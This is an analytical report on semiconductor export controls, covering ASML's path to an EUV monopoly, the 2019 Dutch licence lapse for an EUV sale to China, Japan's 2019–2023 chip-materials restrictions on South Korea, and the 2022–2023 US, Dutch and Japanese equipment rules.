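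Critics in the United States feared that Nikon would use technology from taxpayer-funded laboratories to finish off the American lithography industry. Supporters of the negotiations replied that the consortium was paying for the research and had the right to choose the best manufacturer. When the Commerce Department invited companies to discuss a new lithography consortium in 1997, its under secretary for export administration, William Reinsch, spoke of an opportunity to "regain leadership in international markets".

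US law allowed foreign companies to join such research, but laboratories had to prefer partners that would manufacture in the United States. If a foreign company applied, they also had to consider whether its government gave American organisations similar access. The EUV LLC agreement also required a net benefit to the United States. In practice, the government blocked Nikon and Canon.

That left Silicon Valley Group (SVG), a small American company, as the only established lithography supplier in the programme. Hacker puts SVG's market share at 5 percent and ASML's at 20 percent, which is higher than Schacht and McLoughlin's figure for ASML. The chipmakers did not want to depend on such a small supplier, and Intel pressed for ASML's admission. Admitting a Dutch company was also politically easier, because the American and Japanese chip industries both regarded the Netherlands as neutral ground.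 ASML signed a contract with EUV LLC in June 1999, according to Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999).

VerWey and Hacker disagree about what ASML promised in return. VerWey writes that ASML agreed to build an American factory comparable to its Dutch one, to buy 55 percent of the components for its future EUV machines from US suppliers, and to share what it learned in EUCLIDES, a European research programme on EUV. Hacker writes that it agreed to set up a research centre, that the 55 percent commitment applied only to machines it sold in the United States, and that nobody enforced it.

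Neither set of conditions concerned China. According to VerWey, the US government was responding to political pressure not to spend taxpayers' money on a technology that would be commercialised abroad. *National Technology Policy in Global Markets* (2000), an academic study of the agreement, concluded that it illustrated the difficulty of balancing political and economic goals in such projects. The government wanted an American supplier, but by 1999 no American company had the capability the chipmakers wanted.

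### ASML's acquisitions and partners

ASML offered to buy SVG in 2000. Intel lobbied for the takeover because it doubted that SVG could deliver an EUV machine. After a long national security review, the US government approved it in 2001 on condition that ASML sell SVG's optics business, Tinsley Laboratories. The purchase made ASML the largest lithography company in the world and brought it closer to Intel, which had long bought lithography machines from SVG. It also ended American production of lithography machines. When EUV LLC completed its first full prototype, ASML was the only equipment maker left in the consortium that could develop it into a product.

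The light source was the last major obstacle. The machine has to hit tens of thousands of tiny drops of tin per second with a laser, turning each into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Cymer, a San Diego company, shipped its first complete source of this kind to the Netherlands in 2009 (ASML, 2009). Intel had earlier invested $20 million to keep Cymer going. ASML offered $2.5 billion for the company in late 2012 and then completed the purchase. US government researchers continued to help. LLNL's *Extreme EUV for Chip Manufacturing* (2016) describes a joint project in which Lawrence Livermore simulated the plasma for ASML.

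By 2012 ASML was short of money for EUV, so it asked its customers to invest. VerWey reports that Intel committed $4 billion and that Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC committed $1 billion each. Part of this money bought shares and the rest paid for research. ASML announced that Samsung would pay €503 million for 3 percent of the company and that the three investors would together own 23 percent.

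ASML makes only about 15 percent of an EUV machine itself. The German company Zeiss supplies all the optics, including mirrors so smooth that, if they were enlarged to the size of Germany, their flaws would measure only millimetres. ASML later bought a 24.9 percent stake in the company. Another German company, TRUMPF, makes the lasers, and its vice chairman has called the two firms "virtually merged". The table shows what the main partners contributed and what they could hold back.

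| Partner | Contribution | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| US national laboratories | Early research, first full prototype, later work on the light source | Further research and new inventions |
| Intel, TSMC and Samsung | Research money and share purchases | Money and orders |
| Cymer (US) | Light source | Light sources and spare parts, if the US government restricted their export |
| Zeiss (Germany) | Mirrors | Mirrors, for which ASML has no other supplier |
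| TRUMPF (Germany) | Lasers | Lasers |
| ASML (Netherlands) | Design, assembly, results of European research | Finished machines and servicing |

These ties create trust because a partner that withholds its contribution also hurts itself. ASML can buy EUV mirrors only from Zeiss, which has no other maker of EUV machines to sell them to. Intel, TSMC and Samsung needed the machines for their future chips, and as shareholders they would have lost money if ASML had failed. Each company could therefore spend years on a technology that would be worthless without the others' work.

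The same ties give governments leverage over foreign companies. If the US government stopped Cymer's exports, ASML could not build EUV machines in the Netherlands. But a threat to do this would be hard to carry out, because Intel would get no machines either. The US government does much less harm to its own interests if it lets the American parts go to the Netherlands and claims authority over where the finished machine goes next. The US de minimis and foreign direct product rules work this way, so American companies can keep receiving a machine that the US government denies to Chinese companies.

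A company can reduce this leverage by buying elsewhere. According to Hacker, 80 percent of ASML's spending on suppliers goes to companies in Europe and the Middle East, which makes the company less vulnerable to export restrictions and tariffs.

### What Nikon and Canon tried on their own

Nikon and Canon could not take part in EUV LLC's work or license its inventions, but the Japanese companies were never completely excluded from EUV development. Researchers from Japan, Europe and the United States met at an annual EUV workshop from 1999, and in 2001 a Japanese research association, ASET, began closer technical exchanges with EUV LLC. The Japanese government also gave its companies direct financial support. In 2003, Intel bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to encourage it to commit to EUV.

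Canon and Nikon had also invested in other technologies. Canon had spent heavily on X-ray lithography, which it abandoned in 2001. Nikon worked on EUV while also developing electron-projection lithography, which prints patterns with electrons instead of light. In 2005 it stopped trying to sell that technology because the machines would have processed too few wafers per hour.

Nikon lost more ground with a third project, a machine that used 157 nm light. Ordinary glass absorbed and distorted this light, so the lenses had to be calcium fluoride, a rare and brittle crystal. ASML kept the existing 193 nm light and turned to immersion on the advice of the TSMC researcher Burn Lin. Immersion was the better choice because it needed no new lens material and could reach a half-pitch of 36 nm, while a dry 157 nm machine with an aperture of 0.93 could reach only about 42 nm. By the time Nikon gave up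 on 157 nm in 2005, ASML had 53 percent of the lithography market.

Nikon continued with EUV for several more years. In 2007 it reported that its first two EUV machines would go to Intel and to Selete, a Japanese joint venture. Canon had given up on EUV by 2009, and VerWey dates Nikon's exit to 2011. In its annual report for 2013, Nikon acknowledged that its EUV work had not gone as planned.

Cost was the main reason there was little room for a second supplier of EUV machines. In 2001 ASML and Nikon were taking orders for the machines at $15–20 million each, but by 2010 the price had risen to $120 million. If a company still had to spend $2 billion on development and earned $40 million on each machine, for example, it would have to sell fifty to recover the money. Only a few chipmakers could afford the machines, and the most important ones were already working closely with ASML. Nikon shared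 less of its research with outside companies than ASML did, so it carried more of the risk alone.

It is uncertain how far exclusion from EUV LLC caused this failure. VerWey quotes a former head of the consortium who blamed the lack of competition in EUV on the ban on licensing Japanese suppliers. VerWey gives more weight to ASML's acquisitions, its customers' support and its rivals' bad bets. ASML's change of strategy suggests that membership helped. In 1999 it was also backing electron-beam and ion-beam lithography. Less than two years after joining EUV LLC, it dissolved its electron-beam venture with Applied Materials, while Nikon continued its own electron project until 2005. ASML may have recognised sooner which technology would work because it could see the consortium's results. But exclusion does not explain why Nikon failed with 157 nm light and so lost customers and money that it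 later needed for EUV.

Nikon's experience is also an imperfect guide to what an excluded country will do. A company stops developing a machine when expected sales no longer justify the expense, but a government that cannot buy the machine may keep funding development, as China's has for its own EUV prototype.

### How the Dutch licence lapsed

Most of what is known about the first denial to China comes from anonymous sources. The main account is Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (January 2020). Silicon UK's *US ‘Pressured’ Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale* adds the date of the order, and DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020) covers a later official statement. The table separates the public record from press reports.

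| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | The Chinese chipmaker SMIC orders an EUV machine | Press reports; ASML has never named the customer |
| 2018 | The Dutch government grants an export licence, and US officials begin trying to stop the sale | Two anonymous sources |
| Late 2018 and January 2019 | US and Dutch defence officials discuss the security risks at the Dutch embassy in Washington | Two anonymous sources |
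| 3 June 2019 | In The Hague, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo asks allies not to endanger shared security | Public statement that did not mention chip equipment; three anonymous sources say he urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale |
| 30 June 2019 | The licence expires unused | Public Dutch licence database |
| 18 July 2019 | A White House official raises the sale during Rutte's visit, and Rutte receives an intelligence report on the consequences of China acquiring the technology | A former US official, unnamed |
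| July–August 2019 | The Dutch government grants no new licence in the eight weeks in which it would normally consider a renewal | Public Dutch licence database |
| January 2020 | The US ambassador confirms that Washington wants to discourage exports of chip technology to China | Statement reported by the Dutch newspaper Financieele Dagblad |

US officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. They could have required a US licence only if controlled American parts made up more than 25 percent of the machine's value, the de minimis threshold, which came to $37.5 million for a $150 million machine. Two sources told Reuters that the Commerce Department had audited the EUV machine, and one said its American content fell below the threshold.

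This conflicts with VerWey's claim that ASML's 55 percent promise guaranteed enough American content to bring the machine under US export controls. If 55 percent of the machine's value had been American, a $150 million machine would have contained $82.5 million of American parts. It could have stayed below the threshold only if more than half of those parts needed no licence for China, since the calculation excludes such parts. Hacker's account explains this more simply, because a promise that covered only sales in the United States would not have applied to a machine for China. Washington's months of lobbying the Dutch also support Reuters' source, since Washington could have refused a licence itself if the audit had found enough controlled content.

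By late 2019 the Commerce Department was considering a lower threshold for some cases. At 10 percent, the limit for this machine would have been $15 million of controlled parts.

The evidence that American pressure changed the Dutch decision is strong but indirect. The Dutch government had approved the sale in 2018 and did not approve it again after the US campaign. The White House meeting took place eighteen days after the licence expired, so it cannot have caused the expiry and at most explains why the government did not issue a new licence. Reuters does not explain why ASML had not used the licence before it expired.

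Neither government publicly called the outcome a refusal. The Dutch foreign ministry said it had sovereign discretion over such licences and would not discuss individual cases, and the White House declined to comment. ASML confirmed only that it was still waiting for a decision on a new application. Leaving the application open allowed the Dutch government to meet the American request without announcing a measure against China. CoCom's members had similarly used secrecy to protect themselves from Soviet retaliation.

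### Why EUV was the easiest control to agree on

Because Nikon and Canon were no longer competing in EUV, the Dutch government did not have to worry that they would fill the orders it blocked. Washington needed to convince only the Netherlands, whereas for etching or deposition tools it would have needed at least Japan as well.

China also had no EUV machines in use, so the decision did not cut any plant off from servicing or spare parts. ASML lost a future sale but could still sell older models to its existing Chinese customers. The loss was small for a company with a market value of more than €110 billion, although a Dutch company bore it because of a request from Washington.

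Reuters notes that lithography equipment falls under the Wassenaar Arrangement, and ASML already needed a Dutch licence to export the machine. The Dutch government could therefore stop the sale by not signing a new licence, without passing a law, naming China in a regulation or winning the consent of Wassenaar's other members.

DUV machines were harder to withhold from China than EUV machines in every respect except the Wassenaar listing. Both Nikon and ASML sold them, and Chinese plants were already using them. With multi-patterning, they could also do some of the work of an EUV machine, although ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes 34 lithography steps with DUV and only nine with EUV. ASML expected its sales to China to rise in 2020 whether or not it received the EUV licence.

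## Japan's restrictions on chip materials for South Korea, 2019–2023

On 1 July 2019 the Japanese government announced stricter licensing for exports of three chip materials to South Korea. Both countries are allies of the United States. The main customers were Samsung and SK Hynix, which together had sold about three-quarters of the world's DRAM in late 2017. The restrictions lasted nearly four years. South Korean chipmakers replaced most of the Japanese hydrogen fluoride they had been buying but still bought most of their photoresist from Japan.

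### The three materials

| Material | Use | Japan's share of South Korean imports, January–May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | Etches films and cleans impurities off wafers | 44% |
| Photoresist | Coats the wafer and takes the circuit pattern from the light | 92% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | Replaces glass in flexible screens; also used in printed circuits | 94% |

These shares come from the Korea International Trade Association. *Negotiations on Lifting Korea-Japan Export Restrictions*, in the South Korean newspaper Asia Economy, gives the first two, and *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (Goodman, Kim and VerWey, 2019) gives the third. The polyimide figure depends heavily on the customs category. In a broader category that includes other plastics, Japan supplied only 21 percent in 2018.

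The restriction on photoresist was narrower than the table suggests. It covered only resists for EUV lithography, not those for older machines, according to Makioka and Zhang's *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (2023).

Goodman and colleagues at the US International Trade Commission calculated that each month South Korea bought about $34 million of these materials from Japan and exported $8.4 billion of chips and display parts. If production had stopped completely, South Korean companies would have lost about 250 times as much in exports as their Japanese suppliers.

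### Security measure or retaliation?

According to BSS's *Japan restricts chip, smartphone materials exports to South Korea* (2019), Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) argued that export controls rest on "relations of trust" and that this trust had weakened. Regular talks between the two countries' export-control officials had lapsed after June 2016. Japan also accused South Korea of illegally re-exporting strategic materials to countries such as North Korea and Iran. *Securitizing High-Technology Industries*, an academic article on the dispute, calls this accusation a pretext for a display of economic power.

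South Korea saw the restrictions as retaliation for rulings by its courts, which had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan considered the matter to have been settled decades earlier, when the two countries resumed diplomatic relations. A senior Japanese foreign ministry official had already warned of "responsive measures", according to the Heritage Foundation (2019), an American think tank. In December 2018 Japan had also accused a South Korean destroyer of aiming its fire-control radar at a Japanese patrol aircraft.

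The official's warning makes retaliation a plausible motive, but Japan had legal grounds to require licences. The Japanese foreign policy institute JIIA (2021) notes that all three materials appear on the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement or the Australia Group, which covers ingredients for chemical and biological weapons, including hydrogen fluoride. Japan could tighten its licensing without asking the other members, which made it hard for South Korea to tell whether the decision was about security or politics.

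### From individual licences to the reversal

Until July 2019, Japanese companies could ship the three materials to South Korea under bulk licences, which cover many transactions. From 4 July they needed an individual licence for each contract and had to report the end user and the product's specifications. Companies feared that each application could take three months.

The Japanese government then removed South Korea from its "white list" of trusted destinations. According to EY's *Japan announces stringent licensing procedures for exports to Korea* (2019), it made the decision on 2 August and the change took effect on 28 August. The removal potentially added licensing steps for goods far beyond the chip industry. METI received 40,666 public comments and reported that 95 percent supported the government, although some commenters warned of harm to Japanese suppliers.

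Japan never banned the exports, and METI announced the first individual licence on 8 August. But South Korea responded by tightening its own controls on exports to Japan and deciding in August to end GSOMIA, the agreement under which the two countries share military intelligence, including on North Korea. It suspended that decision in November, before the agreement lapsed.

In September 2019 South Korea also complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), arguing that the licences caused needless delay, cost and uncertainty. According to Third World Network, Japan replied that free trade does not mean trading sensitive goods without controls, and it rejected any discussion of economic effects. Talks in October and November failed, and the WTO set up a panel in July 2020.

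The panel never ruled on Japan's security argument. In March 2023, after three days of talks between export-control officials, Japan agreed to lift the restrictions on the three materials and South Korea agreed to withdraw its complaint, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Unlocks Three Key Semiconductor Materials*. In June Japan announced that South Korea would return to the white list. UTS's *The China factor in Japan and South Korea's rapprochement*, an Australian university report, attributes the reconciliation to shared security concerns and growing Chinese competition in advanced industries. Koo (2025) adds that South Korea needs Japan's consent to join the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement.

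### What happened to supply

South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell from an average of $5.6 million a month in 2018 to almost nothing in August 2019. Photoresist imports jumped to $45 million in July, nearly double the usual amount, probably because chipmakers were stockpiling. Imports of photoresist fell to $29 million in August.

Makioka and Zhang estimated how much of the change was due to the restrictions by comparing Japan's exports of each material to South Korea with its exports to other countries and of other products, from January 2017 to May 2021. For hydrogen fluoride, the effect on the natural logarithm of export value was −2.11, which means exports fell to about 12 percent of what they would otherwise have been. By weight they fell to 2.5 percent, so the average price per kilogram rose almost fivefold. This would be expected if Japanese companies kept selling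 mainly the purest grades, but Makioka and Zhang did not test that explanation. They found no fall in exports of the other two materials.

The next table combines trade association figures from Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate* and *A Wake-Up Call for Accelerated Localization*.

| Material | Change in imports from Japan, January–May 2020 | Japan's share of imports, 2019 | Japan's share of imports, 2022 |
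|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | −85.8% | 32.2% | 7.7% |
| Photoresist | +33.8% | 88.3% | 77.4% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | +7.4% | no figure | 9.6 points lower than in 2019 |

The 2019 shares include six months of restrictions, so they understate the original dependence on Japanese hydrogen fluoride.

Suppliers in other countries replaced only part of the lost Japanese hydrogen fluoride. Japan sold South Korea about $73 million of it in 2018, so a fall of 87.9 percent was worth roughly $64 million. Makioka and Zhang estimate that imports rose by 144 percent from Taiwan, 282 percent from the United States and 7 percent from China. Applied to the 2018 values, these increases total only about $25 million. South Korean production, existing stocks and lower consumption must account for most of the rest. Makioka and Zhang suspect that some Japanese hydrogen fluoride reached South Korea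 through the United States, but American sales to South Korea had been worth only $0.6 million, so this route cannot have replaced much.

Samsung became less exposed to Japanese licensing decisions by finding another source of EUV photoresist in Belgium. The supplier was a joint venture between the Japanese company JSR and the Belgian research centre imec, so the technology still came from a Japanese company. South Korean imports from Belgium in the customs categories for photoresist and polyimide rose more than fivefold.

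### Why hydrogen fluoride was easier to replace

Hydrogen fluoride is fairly simple to produce by treating fluorspar, a common mineral, with sulphuric acid. Removing traces of elements such as arsenic and phosphorus is difficult, because even a few stray atoms can change how the silicon conducts and ruin the chip. Japanese companies bought much of their crude hydrogen fluoride from China and specialised in purifying it. South Korean companies could buy the same crude product, so they only had to master the purification.

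The Taipei Times (2019) reported in August that the South Korean company Foosung already supplied Samsung and SK Hynix, and that another, Soulbrain, was building a plant that it hoped would match the purity of Japanese hydrogen fluoride. By January 2020 the South Korean government had announced that a domestic company could mass-produce hydrogen fluoride of the required purity. By September Samsung was using South Korean hydrogen fluoride in part of its production.

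A new photoresist takes much longer to introduce. Its maker adapts the formula to one customer and one process. The chipmaker tests samples and asks for changes, which can take months, and then needs several more months to check that large batches are consistent. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, a leading Japanese supplier, says developing a new resist can take up to two years. A chipmaker that changes supplier has to repeat the tests even when the formula is nominally the same. It cannot rely on a large stockpile in the meantime, because resist keeps for only three to six months.

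South Korea spent about five times as much on Japanese photoresist as on Japanese hydrogen fluoride, so total sales do not explain the difference. At average 2018 prices of $1.77 per kilogram for hydrogen fluoride and $150 for photoresist, it bought about 41,000 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride and only 2,650 tonnes of photoresist. A plant that purifies hydrogen fluoride can sell one product in bulk, while a resist maker has to recover its research costs from small batches of many formulas.

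These costs had already driven competitors out of EUV resist. DuPont and a subsidiary of the German company Merck had both stopped developing it. The main alternative was Inpria, an American start-up that used tin oxide instead of polymers and whose investors included Samsung and SK Hynix. JSR later bought Inpria, as Jang reported in *Japan Accelerates Semiconductor Process Market Share*.

South Korean companies also had less reason to replace photoresist, because the supply never stopped. Most types were exempt, and in December 2019 METI again allowed three-year bulk licences for some sales of the restricted ones. The case therefore does not show that South Korea would have failed to develop its own EUV resist if Japan had cut it off completely. Polyimide is even weaker evidence of what a cutoff would do, because the restrictions covered only some types and South Korea already had one of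 the largest polyimide manufacturers.

### The South Korean support programme

In August 2019 the South Korean government selected 100 strategic materials, parts and machines and promised 7.8 trillion won over seven years to help companies make them domestically. It aimed to secure supplies of the three restricted materials within a year, from domestic producers or third countries. In July 2020 it extended the list to 338 items and announced more than 5 trillion won of investment by 2022. It also relaxed chemical regulations for substitutes.

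Japan's share of South Korean imports in the original 100 categories fell from 32.6 percent in 2018 to 21.9 percent in 2022. This shows that buyers diversified, but not how much the programme contributed. Overall trade figures are even less useful as evidence. Kim's *The Paradox of Japan's Export Restrictions* cites a South Korean business association's finding that Japan's share of all imports fell after the restrictions, while its share of imported materials and components rose slightly. In 2022 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that localisation had stalled and imports from Japan were growing again.

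Two studies of listed South Korean companies disagree about whether the restrictions encouraged innovation. *Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) found that companies able to produce the restricted materials expanded their plants and sold more, but did not spend more on research. The subsidies were associated with higher profits and had no measurable effect on research. *Three Essays on Innovation* (Lee, 2025) found that both producers and users of the materials spent more on research, and that some producers applied for more patents. Producers became more productive, but users faced higher costs.

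The studies may disagree because they chose different companies and comparison groups. The history of hydrogen fluoride fits Baek and colleagues' result better, because producers already knew much of what they needed to make it but lacked larger plants and customers willing to test their product. According to both studies, domestic producers gained from the restrictions, though Lee's results suggest that their customers bore some of the harm.

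### What Japanese suppliers lost

Sales at Stella Chemifa, a Japanese hydrogen fluoride producer, fell by 21 percent and operating profit fell by 88 percent in the third quarter of 2019 from a year earlier, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*. Makioka and Zhang studied four Japanese materials companies with subsidiaries in South Korea. The parent companies' sales grew by an average of 16.3 percent in 2018, but fell by 0.7 percent in 2019 and 7.9 percent in 2020.

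Some of these sales stayed within the same corporate groups. The South Korean subsidiaries raised their investment by an average of 55.6 percent in 2019 and their sales by 21.2 percent in 2020. Four companies are too few for firm conclusions, and the pandemic also affected their results. The restrictions hurt individual suppliers more than the Japanese industry as a whole. Japan's total production of hydrofluoric acid did not fall, and its hydrogen fluoride exports to the United States nearly doubled.

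American competitors also saw an opportunity. In January 2020 DuPont announced that it would build photoresist production facilities in South Korea. South Korean exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose sixfold, which Makioka and Zhang link to Samsung and SK Hynix moving some production to their Chinese plants, although these exports had been growing before July 2019.

### Dependence after 2023

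Japan's share of South Korean photoresist imports remained below its earlier level after Japan lifted the restrictions. It was 65.4 percent in 2024, down from 93.2 percent in 2018, according to the trade publication SemiMedia (2025). The trade association's figures differ, but both sources show a gradual decline, with Japan still the main supplier.

South Korea also remains exposed to disputes between Japan and China. When China announced a ban on exports to Japan in January 2026, experts warned in The Korea Times (2026) that South Korean industries could suffer because Japanese materials companies depend on Chinese minerals.

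The new hydrogen fluoride plants have a similar weakness. They get about 90 percent of their raw material from China, according to Borecraft's *Samsung and SK hynix face a hydrofluoric acid cost shock from China* (2026), a blog post whose figures need confirmation. It reports that Chinese hydrogen fluoride prices had risen by about 40 percent since January 2026 as sulphuric acid became scarce. Japanese purifiers had also relied on Chinese suppliers, so the South Korean plants replaced only the Japanese stage of the supply chain.

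## The US rules of 2022 and the agreement with the Netherlands and Japan

The Dutch government kept EUV machines out of China by not renewing a single export licence. By 2022 US officials wanted to withhold a much wider range of equipment, made by companies in several countries. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted American sales, before the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to restrict theirs. Both governments agreed to do the same in January 2023. Japan's rules took effect that July and the Dutch rules in September.

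### What the US rules covered

The Commerce Department justified the rules by pointing to the military uses of advanced chips. Its Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using supercomputers and artificial intelligence to speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems for electronic warfare, and design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The bureau also objected to China's surveillance of its own citizens. Because the Chinese government encourages civilian companies to share technology with the armed forces, a supplier often cannot tell whether a plant will make military chips, so the department restricted sales to every plant in China that makes advanced chips, whoever its customers are.

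A new entry on the US control list required a licence to send specified equipment anywhere in China. Allen and Benson (2023), in *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, counted eleven types of equipment in the rules, none of which had a substitute from a foreign company.

The end-use rule for advanced chip production covered far more goods, because it applied to any item under US jurisdiction. The limit for logic chips was 16 nm, so an American company could sell a standard vacuum pump to a Chinese plant that made only 28 nm chips but needed a licence to sell the same pump to a plant making 14 nm chips. The rule also applied to items that Chinese toolmakers would use to build certain chipmaking equipment, so it targeted domestic alternatives as well as chips.

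The rules required "US persons", a term that includes companies, to get the US government's permission before shipping a machine to an advanced Chinese plant, arranging its delivery or servicing it. An American engineer employed by ASML could no longer repair a Dutch machine there without that permission, while a Dutch colleague could.

Officials would review most applications under a presumption of denial, but would judge case by case those for plants in China owned by companies from the United States and certain friendly countries. The exception mattered to Samsung and SK Hynix, which had invested more than $20 billion in Chinese plants in 2020 and 2021, according to a CSIS study of allied legal powers (Allen and Goldston, 2025).

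The Bureau expected only about 80 additional licence applications a year from the equipment controls, but that estimate leaves out sales that companies gave up without applying.

### Why Washington moved before its allies

US officials consulted their main allies while preparing the rules but did not wait for their agreement. Allen and Benson give two reasons. Chinese companies expected controls and were buying equipment as fast as they could, so every month of negotiation would have let them buy more machines. The US government also wanted to show that it would not ask allies to accept costs it was unwilling to bear itself.

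This was a gamble, because the rules did not stop foreign companies from taking over the sales that American companies lost. The department had written new versions of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) for chips and supercomputers, but not for chipmaking equipment in general. A Dutch or Japanese company could still sell a machine to an advanced Chinese plant if the machine contained little controlled American technology and no US person took part in the sale.

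Dutch and Japanese companies did not yet make substitutes for the eleven types of equipment, but the controls gave them a reason to develop some. Suppose a Japanese company would have to spend $2 billion developing a tool to compete with an American one. If it expected sales of $200 million a year and kept a fifth as profit, it would need fifty years to recover the money. If the controls forced its American rival out of a Chinese market worth $2 billion a year, it could take over that market and recover the money in five years. It could then use the tool to compete with the American company elsewhere.

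Allen and Benson thought China on its own would have needed decades to replace the American equipment, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The shorter estimate looks optimistic, since they also thought developing substitutes would cost billions or tens of billions of dollars.

Moving first stopped sales of American equipment immediately, but it also gave Chinese companies warning that Dutch and Japanese controls might follow. Allen and Benson do not discuss this drawback.

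### The agreement of January 2023

American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an agreement in late January 2023. They did not publish it, and some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word, because the three governments still had to settle some details. Taiwan had already announced that it would support enforcement of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR).

Allen and Benson suggest that all three governments kept quiet to make Chinese retaliation less likely. According to CSIS, China's ambassador to the Netherlands had warned of consequences if the Dutch aligned with Washington. Park (2026) writes in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that some Japanese politicians and business leaders worried about Chinese reprisals and about companies that depended on Chinese customers.

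The Dutch government had security reasons of its own to agree. In an internal memo in October 2020, its defence ministry concluded that continued exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO member would one day have to defend itself against advanced weapons. The memo also mentioned an "emphatic appeal" from the United States, so American pressure and Dutch security concerns are hard to separate.

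The contents of the agreement can only be inferred from the rules that followed. In March 2023 the Netherlands and Japan announced that they would restrict more equipment. The table compares their first rules with the American ones. Its sources are the US regulation, Allen and Goldston's study, the Dutch order as published in the government gazette (Staatscourant, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*, 2023), and a law firm's summary of that order (Baker McKenzie, *The Netherlands to introduce supplemental export controls for advanced semiconductor production equipment*, 2023).

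| | United States, October 2022 | Japan, July 2023 | Netherlands, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Listed equipment, plus any item under US jurisdiction if it is for advanced chip production in China | 23 types of equipment | Listed advanced equipment that the EU does not control |
| Countries | China | No country named | All countries outside the EU |
| Customers | Any plant in China that makes advanced chips; separate Entity List | No list of Chinese chipmakers | No list of customers |
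| Servicing | US persons need a licence to service even foreign machines in advanced plants | No comparable restriction | No comparable restriction |
| Licensing policy | Presumption of denial, with exceptions for foreign-owned plants | No presumption of denial, according to Reuters | Case by case, considering the product, its use, the customer and the country |

The allies apparently agreed to little beyond adding advanced equipment to their national control lists. Kevin Wolf, an export-control lawyer and former Commerce Department official, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the agreement would not restrict the activities of Dutch or Japanese citizens, create an equivalent of the Entity List, or control supplies to Chinese toolmakers. The published rules match his description. He concluded that Dutch and Japanese companies would still be able to sell China goods and services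 that their American competitors could not.

Japan listed 23 types of machines and the United States listed eleven, but these counts do not show which government was stricter, because each could divide similar machines into more or fewer entries. The American end-use rule also covered unlisted machines.

Neither ally publicly named China as the target. Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, denied having any particular country in mind. In the Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), the trade minister called the measure "country-neutral", but also mentioned the use of advanced chips in weapons and the special responsibility that came with the country's leading position.

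How strictly the allies apply their rules is harder to judge, because the written rules allow secret decisions. Allen and Benson point out that the Dutch government could switch some applications from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without announcing it. The Dutch order also lets the minister attach conditions to a licence, or withdraw it for reasons of foreign and security policy. Actual Dutch policy may therefore be closer to American policy than it appears in the table.

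Trade figures are also inconclusive. About half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment still went to China in the first three quarters of 2024, but that total includes older machines whose sale none of the three governments wanted to stop.

### What allied law allows

The 2026 CSIS commentary *New Momentum, Old Problems* claims that the Dutch and Japanese governments cannot control items that the Wassenaar Arrangement does not cover. Allen and Goldston found that both governments can, although they lack most of Washington's other powers. Dutch, EU and Japanese law all support their finding.

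The EU's common control list, Annex I of its 2021 dual-use regulation, combines the items agreed in Wassenaar and three other international regimes. Article 9 of the regulation lets a member state require licences for other items for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch Strategic Goods Decree uses this article. As the Dutch government explained to parliament, the decree allows it to create a national control list by ministerial order.

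It used this power for chipmaking equipment in June 2023. In the translation by the law firm Mayer Brown (2023), the order's title refers to equipment "not listed in Annex I". Since Annex I contains the Wassenaar list, the order covers only machines that Wassenaar does not.

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires licences for listed technology (Article 25) and listed goods (Article 48). Most of the items come from international lists, but Article 48 also lets the government control exports it considers a danger to international peace and security. The government cited these powers when it announced the 23 types of equipment.

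Wassenaar allows its members to control goods that are not on its list, which Just Security calls "a regulatory floor, not a ceiling". South Korea better fits what the 2026 commentary describes. Until August 2024, its Foreign Trade Act allowed it to control only goods that members of the international regimes had agreed on by consensus. The act was then amended to include "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which may allow South Korea to join smaller groups.

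The CSIS commentary also claims that the Netherlands and Japan would need to do difficult legislative work before they could join a group controlling DUV machines. Whether they would depends on what the group controls. The Dutch government can add another machine to its list with a new ministerial order, but it lacks the power to restrict named Chinese customers or the whole of China. German officials told CSIS that they could restrict exports to a single country only through sanctions, and EU sanctions require all member states to agree.

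The US and its allies restrict servicing differently partly because they interpret their legal powers differently. US law lets the government control Americans' activities mainly when they contribute to weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence. In 2022 the Commerce Department decided that helping to make advanced chips in China could contribute to such weapons. The allies can also restrict services for weapons of mass destruction, but they do not count help with making advanced chips as such a service. They could perhaps adopt the American interpretation, although their courts might not accept it.

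They can also restrict servicing indirectly by putting spare parts and software on their control lists. Allen and Goldston mention reports that the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to service its machines in China and supply spare parts for them.

Controls on listed goods have other weaknesses. The Dutch order does not require a licence to send a machine to another EU country, and someone might be able to re-export the machine from there if that country had not adopted the Dutch list. EU members may adopt each other's national lists under Article 10, but the Dutch government doubted that many would do so immediately, because few of them had such equipment. Allen and Goldston expect Chinese buyers to use intermediaries, as they did when the United States blocked chip sales to military customers but allowed sales to commercial companies.

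### Stockpiling before the controls

The US equipment restrictions took effect on the day the Commerce Department released them, with a one-month exemption for goods already in transit. Japan announced plans for its own restrictions in March 2023 and put them into force in July. The Netherlands also announced its plans in March, published the order on 30 June and put it into force on 1 September, almost eleven months after the American rules. Chinese companies could use these delays to buy Dutch and Japanese machines.

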